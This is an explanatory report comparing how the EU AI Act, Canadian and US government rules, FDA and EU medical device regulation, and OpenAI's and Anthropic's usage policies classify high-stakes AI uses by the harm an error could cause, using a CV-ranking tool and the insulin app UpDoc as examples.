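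A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, however small its part in the decision, and none of the exemptions apply. *Profiling*, a term from EU data protection law, is the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The exemptions also don't apply to systems that are high-risk under the product route.

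A provider that relies on an exemption must write down its assessment before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing that registration, but the European Parliament and Council kept it because they considered it crucial for public accountability. They did shorten the form. An entry still names the condition the provider relies on, but it no longer has to summarize the grounds or list the countries where the system is on sale. A rejected job applicant who looks up the software can therefore learn that its provider claimed an exemption, but not why the provider thought it qualified. The provider must show regulators the full assessment if they ask, and they can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties.

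### One tool that ranks CVs and one that reformats them

Suppose a company sells software that scores and ranks job applications for a recruiter. The software counts as an AI system because it infers a ranking from the CVs it receives. It is not a banned practice as long as it does not, for example, deduce applicants' race from their photographs or read their emotions in a video interview. It is not part of a product that Annex I covers. But employment is one of the eight areas in Annex III, which lists both filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

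The company's ranking tool is high-risk, even if a recruiter reads every CV afterwards. The exemption for tools that only prepare for a human decision does not cover profiling, and scoring applicants is profiling because it uses their personal data to predict how well they would do the job. The European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk employment tool.

Suppose the company sells a tool that only copies each CV into a standard template. Employers use it in recruitment, but it performs a narrow procedural task and does not evaluate candidates. The company can claim the exemption, document its reasoning and register the tool. If a later version adds a match score out of ten, the tool becomes high-risk.

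The reformatting tool can still lose someone a job by leaving a degree out of the template. The recruiter may then reject the applicant, just as if the ranking tool had put them last, and is unlikely to notice the omission. Exempting the tool is reasonable if such mistakes are rare and someone usually catches them, but the company does not have to show that either is true.

Selling the two tools together may change their classification. The law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* reports that the draft guidelines also cover linked systems and agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. On that reading, a reformatting step inside a ranking service would probably lose its exemption.

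### How a use gets onto the list

The Commission can itself add uses to Annex III, and an addition takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within a few months. Under Article 7, the new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Adding a ninth area or a new ban would require a new law.

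artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* reproduces the criteria that the Commission must consider when it judges that risk. They come closer to a legal test of the cost of an error than anything else in the Act:

- the system's intended purpose;
- how widely people use it or are likely to use it;
- what data it processes, especially sensitive data such as health records;
- how autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override it before harm results;
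- any harm that its use has already caused, or significant concerns about such harm;
- how intense the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or fall mainly on one group;
- how far the people affected depend on the outcome, for instance because they can't opt out;
- whether they are vulnerable or have much less power than the deployer;
- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome;
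- how large and how likely the benefits are;
- whether other EU laws already provide redress or prevent the risk.

The Act's criteria cover most of what determines how much harm an error would do, including severity, scale, reversibility and who bears the harm. They also count the benefits, which many safety rules ignore. But they have no weights or thresholds, so two careful officials could disagree about the same use. They also don't call for measuring how often systems of a given kind are wrong. Past harm gives some evidence of this, but only after the errors have done damage.

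Under the criterion on reversibility, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, and the Commission considers only those harms when it assesses a new use. If an agency wrongly stops someone's benefits and restores them the next day, the law could still treat the outcome as hard to reverse. The criterion can therefore hardly ever count in favour of leaving a use off the list.

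The Commission may also remove a use from the list if it no longer poses significant risks and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The criteria apply only to changes in the list, so a provider whose CV tool does unusually little harm cannot use them to get that tool out of the tier. According to the European Commission, the Act requires a review of the list every year.

### What a high-risk provider must do

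The central duty is risk management, which continues for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them in normal use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also first define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds", then test the system against them before the system goes on sale. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Other duties cover training data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, cybersecurity and post-market monitoring.

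Deployers have fewer duties than providers. They must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor how the system performs. Some, including public bodies and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

Error rates matter at this stage, but no article of the AI Act sets a maximum, whereas IEC 61508 attaches a failure rate to each of its levels. The provider chooses thresholds that suit the intended purpose and, for most uses in Annex III, certifies its own compliance. The company with the CV-ranking tool could decide that wrongly screening out 5% of qualified applicants is acceptable, then show that the tool meets that target. A regulator could challenge the figure later. Until then, a company that profits from sales sets the limit on errors that harm other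 people, much like the clinic that left the patient's loss out of its calculation.

### Why the tier ignores the error rate

The Act puts a CV-ranking tool that screens out one qualified applicant in a thousand in the same tier as one that screens out one in five. The argument for ignoring the difference is largely practical. A provider knows what it is selling a tool for before anyone uses it, but the error rate depends on the employer, the job and the applicants, and it can change with the next model update. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 representative applications with no mistakes, and in hiring it is often unclear what counts as a mistake.

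If a low error rate could exempt a system from the high-risk tier, providers would have a reason to choose easy tests, and regulators would have to examine those tests to find out whether the high-risk rules applied. A low average would also not justify an exemption, since a tool can be right about most applicants while making most of its mistakes on people over fifty.

One objection to sorting by use is that it leaves out the probability of harm, which is half of the Act's own definition of risk. A deployer can roughly judge from the use how serious an error would be, but not how often the system makes one or whether a person would do better. A tool that makes far fewer errors than the recruiters it assists must still meet the same high-risk duties, and the cost of complying may keep it off the market. A tool outside the high-risk list has none of these duties, however often it fails.

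The objection is weaker for listed uses than for unlisted ones. A provider with an accurate system for a listed use can at least meet its testing duties more easily, and the evidence it has to collect is what anyone would need to show that the system is better than a recruiter. If an unlisted use turns out to go wrong often, the high-risk duties do not apply until the Commission adds the use to the list or lawmakers change the Act, and people may be harmed before then. Sorting by use is a sensible way to begin, but how well it protects people depends on how well lawmakers guessed where harm would occur.

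### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board amended in June 2025, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use automation to make or support administrative decisions. The assessment has about a hundred questions. Answers about matters such as the people affected, the data and the reversibility of the decision add up to a raw score. Answers about safeguards earn separate points, and a department that gets at least 80% of those has its raw score cut by 15%. The result puts the system at one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75% of the maximum. Effects range from brief and reversible at level I to permanent at level IV. Expert review begins at level II, and from level III a person must make the final decision. The EU's single high-risk tier lacks this gradation. However,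 the Canadian scores still depend on judgement, and departments assess their own projects.

US federal agencies decide case by case which AI uses are *high-impact*. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, applies the term to AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An output that officials treat as one consideration among several may not qualify. The memorandum lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, but an agency may determine in writing that a particular use does not meet the definition. For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements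 unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. Both schemes cover only the government's own use of AI, so they don't apply to a private employer's CV-ranking tool.

### What applies in December 2026

The EU's bans, transparency duties and rules for general-purpose models now apply, but the high-risk duties do not yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

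The main reasons were that the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

The European Commission's guidance was late too. It was due on 2 February 2026, but the draft was not published until 19 May, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance company's guide, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It had apparently not done so by early December. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret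 the Act authoritatively, but regulators are likely to start from them. The part on products will need revising because lawmakers changed the definition of a safety component after the draft came out.

If a system is already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, its provider has to comply only after making a significant change to its design. Once one copy has been lawfully sold, later copies of the same model are exempt too. A company that starts selling a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore go on selling it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Providers of tools built on language models often replace the underlying model within months, so how long their exemption lasts will depend largely on whether that counts as a significant change.

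## How do medical regulators grade software by the harm of a wrong output?

The EU AI Act largely bases its risk tier for medical software on the older medical device rules, which tie a maker's duties more closely to the harm a wrong output could do to a patient. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. This includes a program that looks for tumours in scans but not one that sends out the hospital's bills.

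### The 2014 grid

US and EU regulators have both drawn on a grid in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The document comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators agree on common approaches. The grid covers software that is itself a medical device, such as an app that calculates drug doses, but not the software inside a pacemaker.

The rows describe the patient's condition. A condition is *critical* if the patient needs a correct and timely diagnosis or treatment to avoid death or long-term disability. It is *serious* if errors could lead to lasting harm or an unnecessary operation but there is usually more time, and *non-serious* otherwise. The columns describe how people use the output. Software *informs* care if it supplies background or options that nobody will act on right away. It *drives* care if it guides the next steps, for instance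 by sorting patients by urgency. It *treats or diagnoses* if someone will act on the output immediately or soon.

| Patient's condition | Software informs | Software drives | Software treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

Software that reads a brain scan to tell whether a stroke comes from a clot or a bleed is in Category IV. The drug that dissolves a clot can kill a patient who is bleeding, and doctors have only hours to decide. Software that shows doctors the current stroke guidelines is in Category II, because they still make the diagnosis themselves.

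As extra protection for people without medical training, a serious condition counts as critical when they use software for it without professional support. An app that tells such a patient how to treat a serious condition therefore moves from Category III to Category IV.

Like the AI Act's tiers, the grid doesn't account for how often the software is wrong. But its columns reflect how likely an error is to reach the patient, which the Act's tiers mostly leave out. A doctor who gets only background information from a program has other evidence to compare it with, so they should catch more of its errors. This is an assumption, and nobody has to measure how many errors doctors catch before placing a product on the grid.

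The categories carry no legal duties, and each country decides what evidence to require. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) presents them in its *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* as a way for manufacturers and regulators to identify risk more clearly. In January 2025, IMDRF (2025) added a longer document on risks specific to software, with examples of how a product's design and intended use can create hazards.

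### The three US classes

The FDA puts devices of every kind, from bandages to pacemakers, into three classes.

| Class | Typical device | What the maker usually has to show |
|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Elastic bandage | That it follows general rules on registration, labelling and manufacturing quality. Most products need no FDA review before sale |
| II (moderate risk) | Infusion pump | That the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, mainly through performance tests and sometimes with clinical data |
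| III (high risk) | Implanted pacemaker | That the product itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials |

The Class II route is called *510(k)*, after a section of the law, and the older product is called the *predicate*. A device with no predicate starts in Class III, but its maker can ask the FDA to move it to Class I or II through the *De Novo* route. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, most of them through 510(k).

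The FDA classifies a device by which controls it thinks are enough to make the device reasonably safe. The severity of possible harm is only one factor in that judgement. An infusion pump can kill a patient by delivering too much of a drug, yet most pumps are in Class II because regulators know how they fail and what tests to require.

The 510(k) route saves makers from proving again what regulators already accept about similar products. It sets no general limit on errors. The FDA compares the new product with an older one, called the predicate, so the result is reassuring only to the extent that the predicate was safe and the new product closely resembles it.

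### Rule 11 in the EU

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation assigns software to one of four classes, mainly by the worst harm a decision based on its output could cause. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is Class IIa by default, Class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and Class III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body is Class IIa, or Class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is Class I.

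The words "may cause" set no minimum probability. Read literally, they could put much diagnostic software in Class III, since almost any missed diagnosis can kill somebody. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national regulators, avoids this by using the 2014 grid. Category IV corresponds to EU Class III, Category III to Class IIb, and Categories I and II to Class IIa.

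For makers of simple tools, the line between Class I and Class IIa matters most. They can generally certify Class I software themselves, but an independent body has to check anything in Class IIa or above. Even a simple program that suggests treatment options for a minor rash can therefore face an outside assessment and, as a result, the AI Act's heaviest duties.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision that would bring Rule 11 closer to the 2014 grid and let some low-impact software move down to Class I. That software would usually also leave the AI Act's high-risk tier. The proposal would also move medical devices to Section B of the Act's Annex I, where most of the Act's duties don't apply directly. The European Parliament and the Council must both agree to the proposal, and the current Rule 11 applies until a revised one takes effect.

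### Decision support that is not a device in the US

Some software that advises doctors is not a device at all under US law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded *clinical decision support*, meaning software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care, if it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them:

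- The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis in a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional with recommendations but does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

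Software that fails any of these remains a device. For example, a program that interprets the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a device because the stream counts as a pattern, whereas a single laboratory glucose result counts as medical information. Urgency also matters, because the FDA does not think a doctor can properly review a recommendation during an emergency. It cites *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it.

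Doctors need more than a general description of the software to review its recommendations. In one FDA example, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and doctors are told it was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The FDA still considers it a device because doctors can't see which facts about the patient it used, which mattered most, or whether the training cases resemble their own patients.

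None of the four conditions depends on how much harm an error could cause. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs can be exempt if the oncologist has time to read the studies behind the ranking, even though the wrong drug could be fatal. In the EU, the same program would be at least Class IIa and probably higher, because Rule 11 makes no exception for users who can check the output. US law treats software that recommends treatments to patients as a device even if the illness is minor, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

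The exclusion therefore depends mainly on how likely someone is to catch an error, and secondarily on how severe the error would be. It does not cover software that meets the legal criteria for Class III, and the government can bring a product back under device law if the product would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The developer only has to make checking possible. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can follow the explanation, but it does not require them to show how many errors doctors catch.

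### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on decision support software on 6 January 2026, and reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives a doctor a single recommendation. *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates*, by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, describes a specific output as the old "bright line", because software had to list several options, rather than name one diagnosis or treatment, to avoid being classed as a device.

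The FDA still interprets the law that way. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions, the agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements, a policy called *enforcement discretion*. The software is still legally a device, and the FDA could change the policy because the guidance isn't binding.

| FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | FDA still regulates |
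|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's long-term risk of events such as heart attacks | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one antibiotic, based on symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Recommends one course of care for chronic back pain | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis | Analyses the scan itself |

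The last pair matters for language models, which are good at turning a specialist's notes into a draft report. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* reports that Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, sees two uses in radiology where the new guidance reverses the old.

The change makes sense where medicine has one right answer, since adding bad options to the list would help nobody. But the software may wrongly conclude that only one diagnosis fits. The doctor then sees one confidently stated answer and no alternatives that might prompt a second thought. Rao and colleagues found that language models are weak at differential diagnosis, which makes this mistake more likely.

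In the same month, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, which it had adopted from IMDRF. Under that guidance, makers were to show that the software's output was clinically related to the condition, that the software processed its data correctly, and that it worked as intended in its target patients. Independent review of this evidence was more important for software in higher categories on the 2014 grid. The new decision support guidance still links to IMDRF's copy of the document and to the grid, but the FDA no longer has its own guidance that ties the four categories to evidence.

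### The FDA's two axes for generative AI

Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, is hard to fit into these rules because users can ask it anything and it may answer the same question differently each time. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper about medical devices that use it. The paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not draft or final guidance, proposes no change in policy, and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

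The paper places each function of a product on two axes. One is *activity*, or how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it:

- giving information without directing anyone, such as a risk score for future heart disease;
- directing someone to act, such as strongly urging a patient to seek emergency care;
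- taking an action under a clinician's supervision;
- taking an action with full autonomy.

The other axis is the *consequence* of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe, and risk rises along both axes. In the FDA examples described in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or on how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin, ranks high even though the software only provides information.

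When software acts by itself, the harm an error could cause can also affect its risk grade more than the type of task does. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks as lower risk than autonomously starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke patient. An unnecessary course of antibiotics usually does little harm, whereas the stroke drug can cause a fatal bleed.

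Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA suggests treating the distinction between informing and directing users as a continuum. A chatbot might begin by explaining what causes chest pain and, ten messages later, tell the user that theirs is probably indigestion. The FDA is therefore considering how to assess whole conversations, since a product whose first reply looks harmless may give instructions later.

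The agency also doubts that adding "talk to your doctor" makes advice less directive. Someone who reads that their chest pain is probably indigestion may well stay at home despite that phrase. If a stock phrase could lower the software's rank, every maker would add it without making patients safer.

Tools for patients may be ranked as higher-risk than the same tools for professionals because patients are less able to tell when an answer is wrong. The FDA raises a similar question about generalists who use software on a specialist's subject. According to Crowell & Moring, the FDA is also considering a higher rank for software that measures something or processes a signal, since users often can't check a reading, even when the software gives no advice. Arnold & Porter note that the concern about patients resembles the legal condition that a doctor must be able to review the basis for a recommendation.

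The FDA proposes to reflect these problems on the consequence axis, which would combine how much harm an error does with how likely the user is to notice it. The two are better kept apart. A wrong insulin dose does the same damage whether a nurse or a parent gives it, but the nurse is more likely to notice the mistake. Ranking the parent's tool higher is reasonable, but a single high score doesn't show whether the maker should help users spot errors or limit the dose the software can suggest.

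*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing risk in medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. In this comparison, activity represents probability, because more autonomous software leaves fewer chances to stop a mistake. But probability also depends on how often the software is wrong, which the activity axis doesn't measure. Two fully autonomous products would have the same position on the axis even if one were wrong a hundred times as often as the other, so the error rate has to come from testing.

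### Testing software like a doctor

The usual way to test medical software is to run it on a representative sample of the cases it will face. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA thinks generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this. The FDA is considering a competency-based approach, similar to how medical schools and licensing boards assess new doctors. They examine a range of skills, supervise the doctor in practice, and then infer that the doctor can handle other cases.

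The process would begin with *benchmarking*, which means running many standard tests without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which a maker would use those relevant to its product:

| Area | What the tests would cover |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within the intended purpose; admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculations such as doses; clear communication |
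| Generalisability | Consistent answers across repeated runs and rewordings; performance for different groups of people |
| Agents | Planning safely, noticing when a tool fails, and stopping for human approval before irreversible steps |

Some of these tests are well aimed at known failures. A test of information gathering would show whether a model asks about the last insulin dose when a caregiver doesn't mention it, which is when the models in Healey and colleagues' study mostly went wrong. Tests of emergencies would count both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals, because a tool that sends everyone to hospital also does harm.

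The FDA would have makers test the finished product, not just the model inside it. A model that gives a good answer by itself may give a bad one after a company adds its own instructions, documents and filters. The graders, whether people or language models, would be independent of both the maker and the model's developer.

Benchmarks alone may not show how a product works with real patients, so *clinical confirmation* would follow. There are five methods, in order of increasing rigour:

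- running the product on records of past patients;
- *shadow deployment*, where it works on live cases but nobody treating the patients sees the output;
- conversations with actors who play patients;
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases;
- a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and could be a randomised trial.

The evidence a maker needs would depend on the product's risk, and the FDA does not expect every product to need a prospective study. It also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. For questions with no single correct answer, a product might be judged against the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. The choice matters as much here as it did for Microsoft's diagnostic system, because a product could beat the median doctor and still fall well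 short of a panel.

An exam can sample a doctor's knowledge because human skills tend to go together, so someone who can work out a child's dose of one drug can usually do it for another. Language models' skills are less consistent, as Ravikumar's tests with films and toys showed. So passing a test on common drugs may be weaker evidence that a model can handle rare ones than it would be for a doctor. Rewording questions and repeating runs helps expose unstable answers, but it can't reveal a failure on a subject the test leaves out.

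Public benchmarks can also mislead, because their questions may have been in the model's training data, or most models may already score too well for the test to separate them. Lenz makes the more basic objection that a maker normally derives its pass mark from a specification of what the product should do, but the paper doesn't explain how to write one for a product whose outputs vary and may keep changing. The FDA has asked for advice on how many cases a confirmation study would need. For rare, severe errors, the rule of three makes that number large.

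### What the FDA paper leaves open

*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, identifies three gaps in the FDA's paper. The FDA does not explain which functions count as devices, including whether health chatbots do. It also does not say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or make clear how the grid relates to Classes I to III.

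So a company whose app advises patients about chest pain can tell that its product ranks high, but not whether it needs a 510(k) or a full approval, or whether shadow deployment would be enough. The answer could change the cost of getting to market by millions of dollars.

Comments closed on 19 October 2026. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the comments will inform future guidance, which Covington thinks could take months or years. The FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. Meanwhile, companies have a reason to stick to products that aren't regulated. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig," so many are concentrating on administrative tools and products that follow established guidelines.

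### UpDoc on every grid

These schemes can treat the same product differently, as they do with an insulin app called UpDoc. The FDA (2025) cleared it (K253281) on 23 December 2025 for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rules for changing the dose. The patient then types, chats or speaks to report blood sugar, meals, symptoms and doses taken, and the software applies the clinician's rules to work out the next dose.

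It is unclear whether the cleared product contains a language model. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 the company announced clearance for what the company calls the first medical device software with patient-facing language models. The FDA describes a "Conversation Service" in its documents but never mentions a language model there, and the health department's spokesperson said that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device. The FDA may not count a product as a generative AI device if its model only collects and relays information, or the cleared version may not use a language model.

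| Scheme | UpDoc's place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 grid | Probably Category III or IV | The patient acts on the dose, so the software treats. The category depends on whether the condition counts as serious or critical |
| US classes | Class II | The FDA found it equivalent to d-Nav, an earlier insulin calculator |
| EU Rule 11 | Probably Class IIb or III | A wrong dose can cause serious deterioration or death |
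| US decision support exclusion | Not excluded | It gives instructions to patients |
| FDA's two axes | Directs action, with a high consequence | The FDA's own example of insulin advice ranks high |

Only the US class is an official decision, and it looks the mildest. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* records that UpDoc's software documentation met the requirements for a "major level of concern", the agency's label for software whose failure could lead to death or serious injury. The FDA nevertheless put the product in Class II, under a regulation originally written for calculators that predict lung function. The company tested the software, its security and whether people could use it safely, but the clearance involved no clinical testing.

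That is easier to defend because the software has little freedom. By default, it can't change a dose by more than 20% at a time, and the clinician decides how often it may raise the dose, from every three days to every ten. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention. The company may later make certain changes without a new clearance, but the dosing logic must remain *deterministic*, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

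Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) argues that if a language model does run the conversation, the main danger is that it will pass on the wrong facts, not that it will invent a dose. Suppose a patient reports a dangerously low blood sugar of 62 and the software records 162. The dosing rules may then work correctly and still raise a 40-unit dose, though by default to no more than 48 units. The app would also fail to tell the patient to eat something sweet, which they need to do within minutes.

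The limits that make UpDoc safer also restrict who can use it. A patient needs a prescription and a clinician who has set up the plan, and the clearance excludes children and anyone with type 1 diabetes. A parent who wants insulin advice at night for a diabetic child can't use UpDoc but can still ask a general chatbot.

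## What do AI companies permit in high-stakes settings?

The FDA has not cleared general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as medical devices, so the rules that most directly apply when a parent asks one about insulin are the companies' own. A *usage policy* is the part of a provider's terms that sets out what customers may do with its models. It applies across borders, the provider can rewrite it within weeks, and the usual penalty for breaking it is loss of access. Like the EU AI Act's tiers, these policies sort uses by how much harm an error could do and set no limit on how often a model may be wrong.

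### How OpenAI stopped reviewing applications in advance

When OpenAI first let outside developers build on GPT-3, an early language model, it reviewed their applications one at a time. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records how this process changed and then ended. In March 2021 the company added detailed case-by-case requirements, and its guidelines that year separated uses it would almost always approve from uses it disallowed. In March 2022 it reorganised the rules around "App Review". From October 2022 developers could launch as soon as they submitted an application. On 9 November 2022 OpenAI dropped registration and would instead monitor for violations using automated and manual methods.

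OpenAI (2021) said its progress on safeguards made it possible to remove the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021. A developer's forum post, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, quotes the company as saying it believed monitoring would be "more effective at preventing misuse" and would reduce friction for developers. A spokesperson later said that OpenAI had approved the overwhelming majority of the apps it vetted and that its monitoring had improved significantly.

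The high approval rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers with unacceptable ideas may never have applied. The old review also can't have revealed much about how risky an app was. One version of OpenAI's registration form asked for a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of under two minutes. A reviewer could learn from these that an app gave insulin advice, and so roughly how bad a mistake would be, but not how often the app was wrong or whether a nurse would see its answers first.

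Monitoring is better at catching misuse than honest mistakes. A request for help with a phishing email is recognizable from its text, but a wrong insulin dose looks much like a right one. OpenAI's switch from advance review to monitoring therefore probably weakened protection against mistakes more than protection against malice, and OpenAI cited only misuse when explaining it. Still, it is hard to see how advance review could have continued, since ChatGPT came out three weeks after registration ended and its users can choose a new task with every message.

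### OpenAI's rules since November 2026

The version in force since 20 November 2026 prohibits "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". OpenAI counts as actions any decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or other consequential interests. It gives twelve examples of sensitive areas:

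- critical infrastructure and product safety components;
- education, housing and employment;
- financial activities and credit, and insurance;
- legal and medical matters;
- essential government services and migration;
- national security, intelligence and law enforcement.

Much of this overlaps with the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), the areas were almost the same, but the rule covered high-stakes "decisions". The new word matters for agents because one that files a tax return or moves a client's savings may do serious damage without making what a lawyer would call a decision about a person. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the change as a clarification. The policy doesn't define human review, so it leaves open who must do it and how thorough it must be.

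A separate OpenAI rule covers professional advice. The October 2025 wording prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, but didn't specify who was providing the advice. Kalshi, a betting platform, falsely announced that ChatGPT would no longer give health or legal advice. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Clears the Air* quotes OpenAI's Karan Singhal, who replied that the model's behaviour had not changed. Law firms read the rule as applying to businesses, and Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* advised companies to require oversight by a licensed professional for all professional recommendations.

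The current rule applies to people "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others, and it forbids them to imply that the AI holds professional credentials. A start-up that sells an insulin adviser built on OpenAI's model therefore needs a licensed professional. A parent who asks ChatGPT about a child's insulin dose breaks no rule, and neither does OpenAI, since the policy binds its customers. The distinction has some merit, because a product sold as an insulin adviser invites more trust than a general chatbot does. But if the parent acts on the answer, a wrong dose is just as dangerous to the child whichever product suggested it.

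OpenAI still reviews uses case by case where customers are few and the stakes are high. Customers need its approval before using its models for national security, intelligence or law enforcement, and platforms need it before reselling direct access to the models. OpenAI may also exempt some partners from other restrictions after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards.

### Anthropic's eleven areas and six physical actions

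Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November 2026, is more detailed. It applies the term "high-risk" to two groups of uses, neither of which matches the AI Act's tier of that name. One group consists of recommendations in eleven areas.

| Area | Examples of what the rules cover |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advising someone on their case, preparing documents for them to file |
| Medical | Diagnosing, or starting, stopping or adjusting a treatment, including its dose |
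| Finance | Recommending particular investments, advising someone on their own taxes |
| Credit | Approving or refusing a loan, assessing creditworthiness |
| Insurance | Pricing a policy, deciding a claim |
| Housing | Ranking rental applications, starting an eviction |
| Employment | Ranking candidates, setting pay or shifts, dismissing a worker |
| Education and credentials | Deciding admissions, marking a final exam, finding a student guilty of cheating |
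| Healthcare access | Setting waiting-list priority, ending a treatment programme |
| Public benefits and services | Determining who gets a benefit, and how much |
| Legal status and adjudication | Recommending the outcome of a civil case or an asylum claim |

For all of these, Anthropic requires a qualified person to meaningfully review the recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, the authority to change it, and any licence the law requires for the activity. The reviewer remains responsible for the result. The customer must also tell anyone who receives the advice or is the subject of the decision that AI helped produce it.

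Criminal justice isn't on the list because Anthropic bans customers outright from using Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence. The AI Act, by contrast, allows many law enforcement uses if they meet its requirements for high-risk systems.

The other group is physical actions, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, lists as new in this version. The rules apply when hardware acts on the model's output without a person's approval and is able to do one of six things:

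- move through a space that people may share, as a car or drone does;
- apply enough force to injure someone;
- control hazardous energy or materials, such as high voltage or toxic chemicals;
- act on the human body, for example by giving a drug;
- control safety systems such as fire alarms and emergency shutoffs;
- run an industrial process in which a fault could injure workers or the public.

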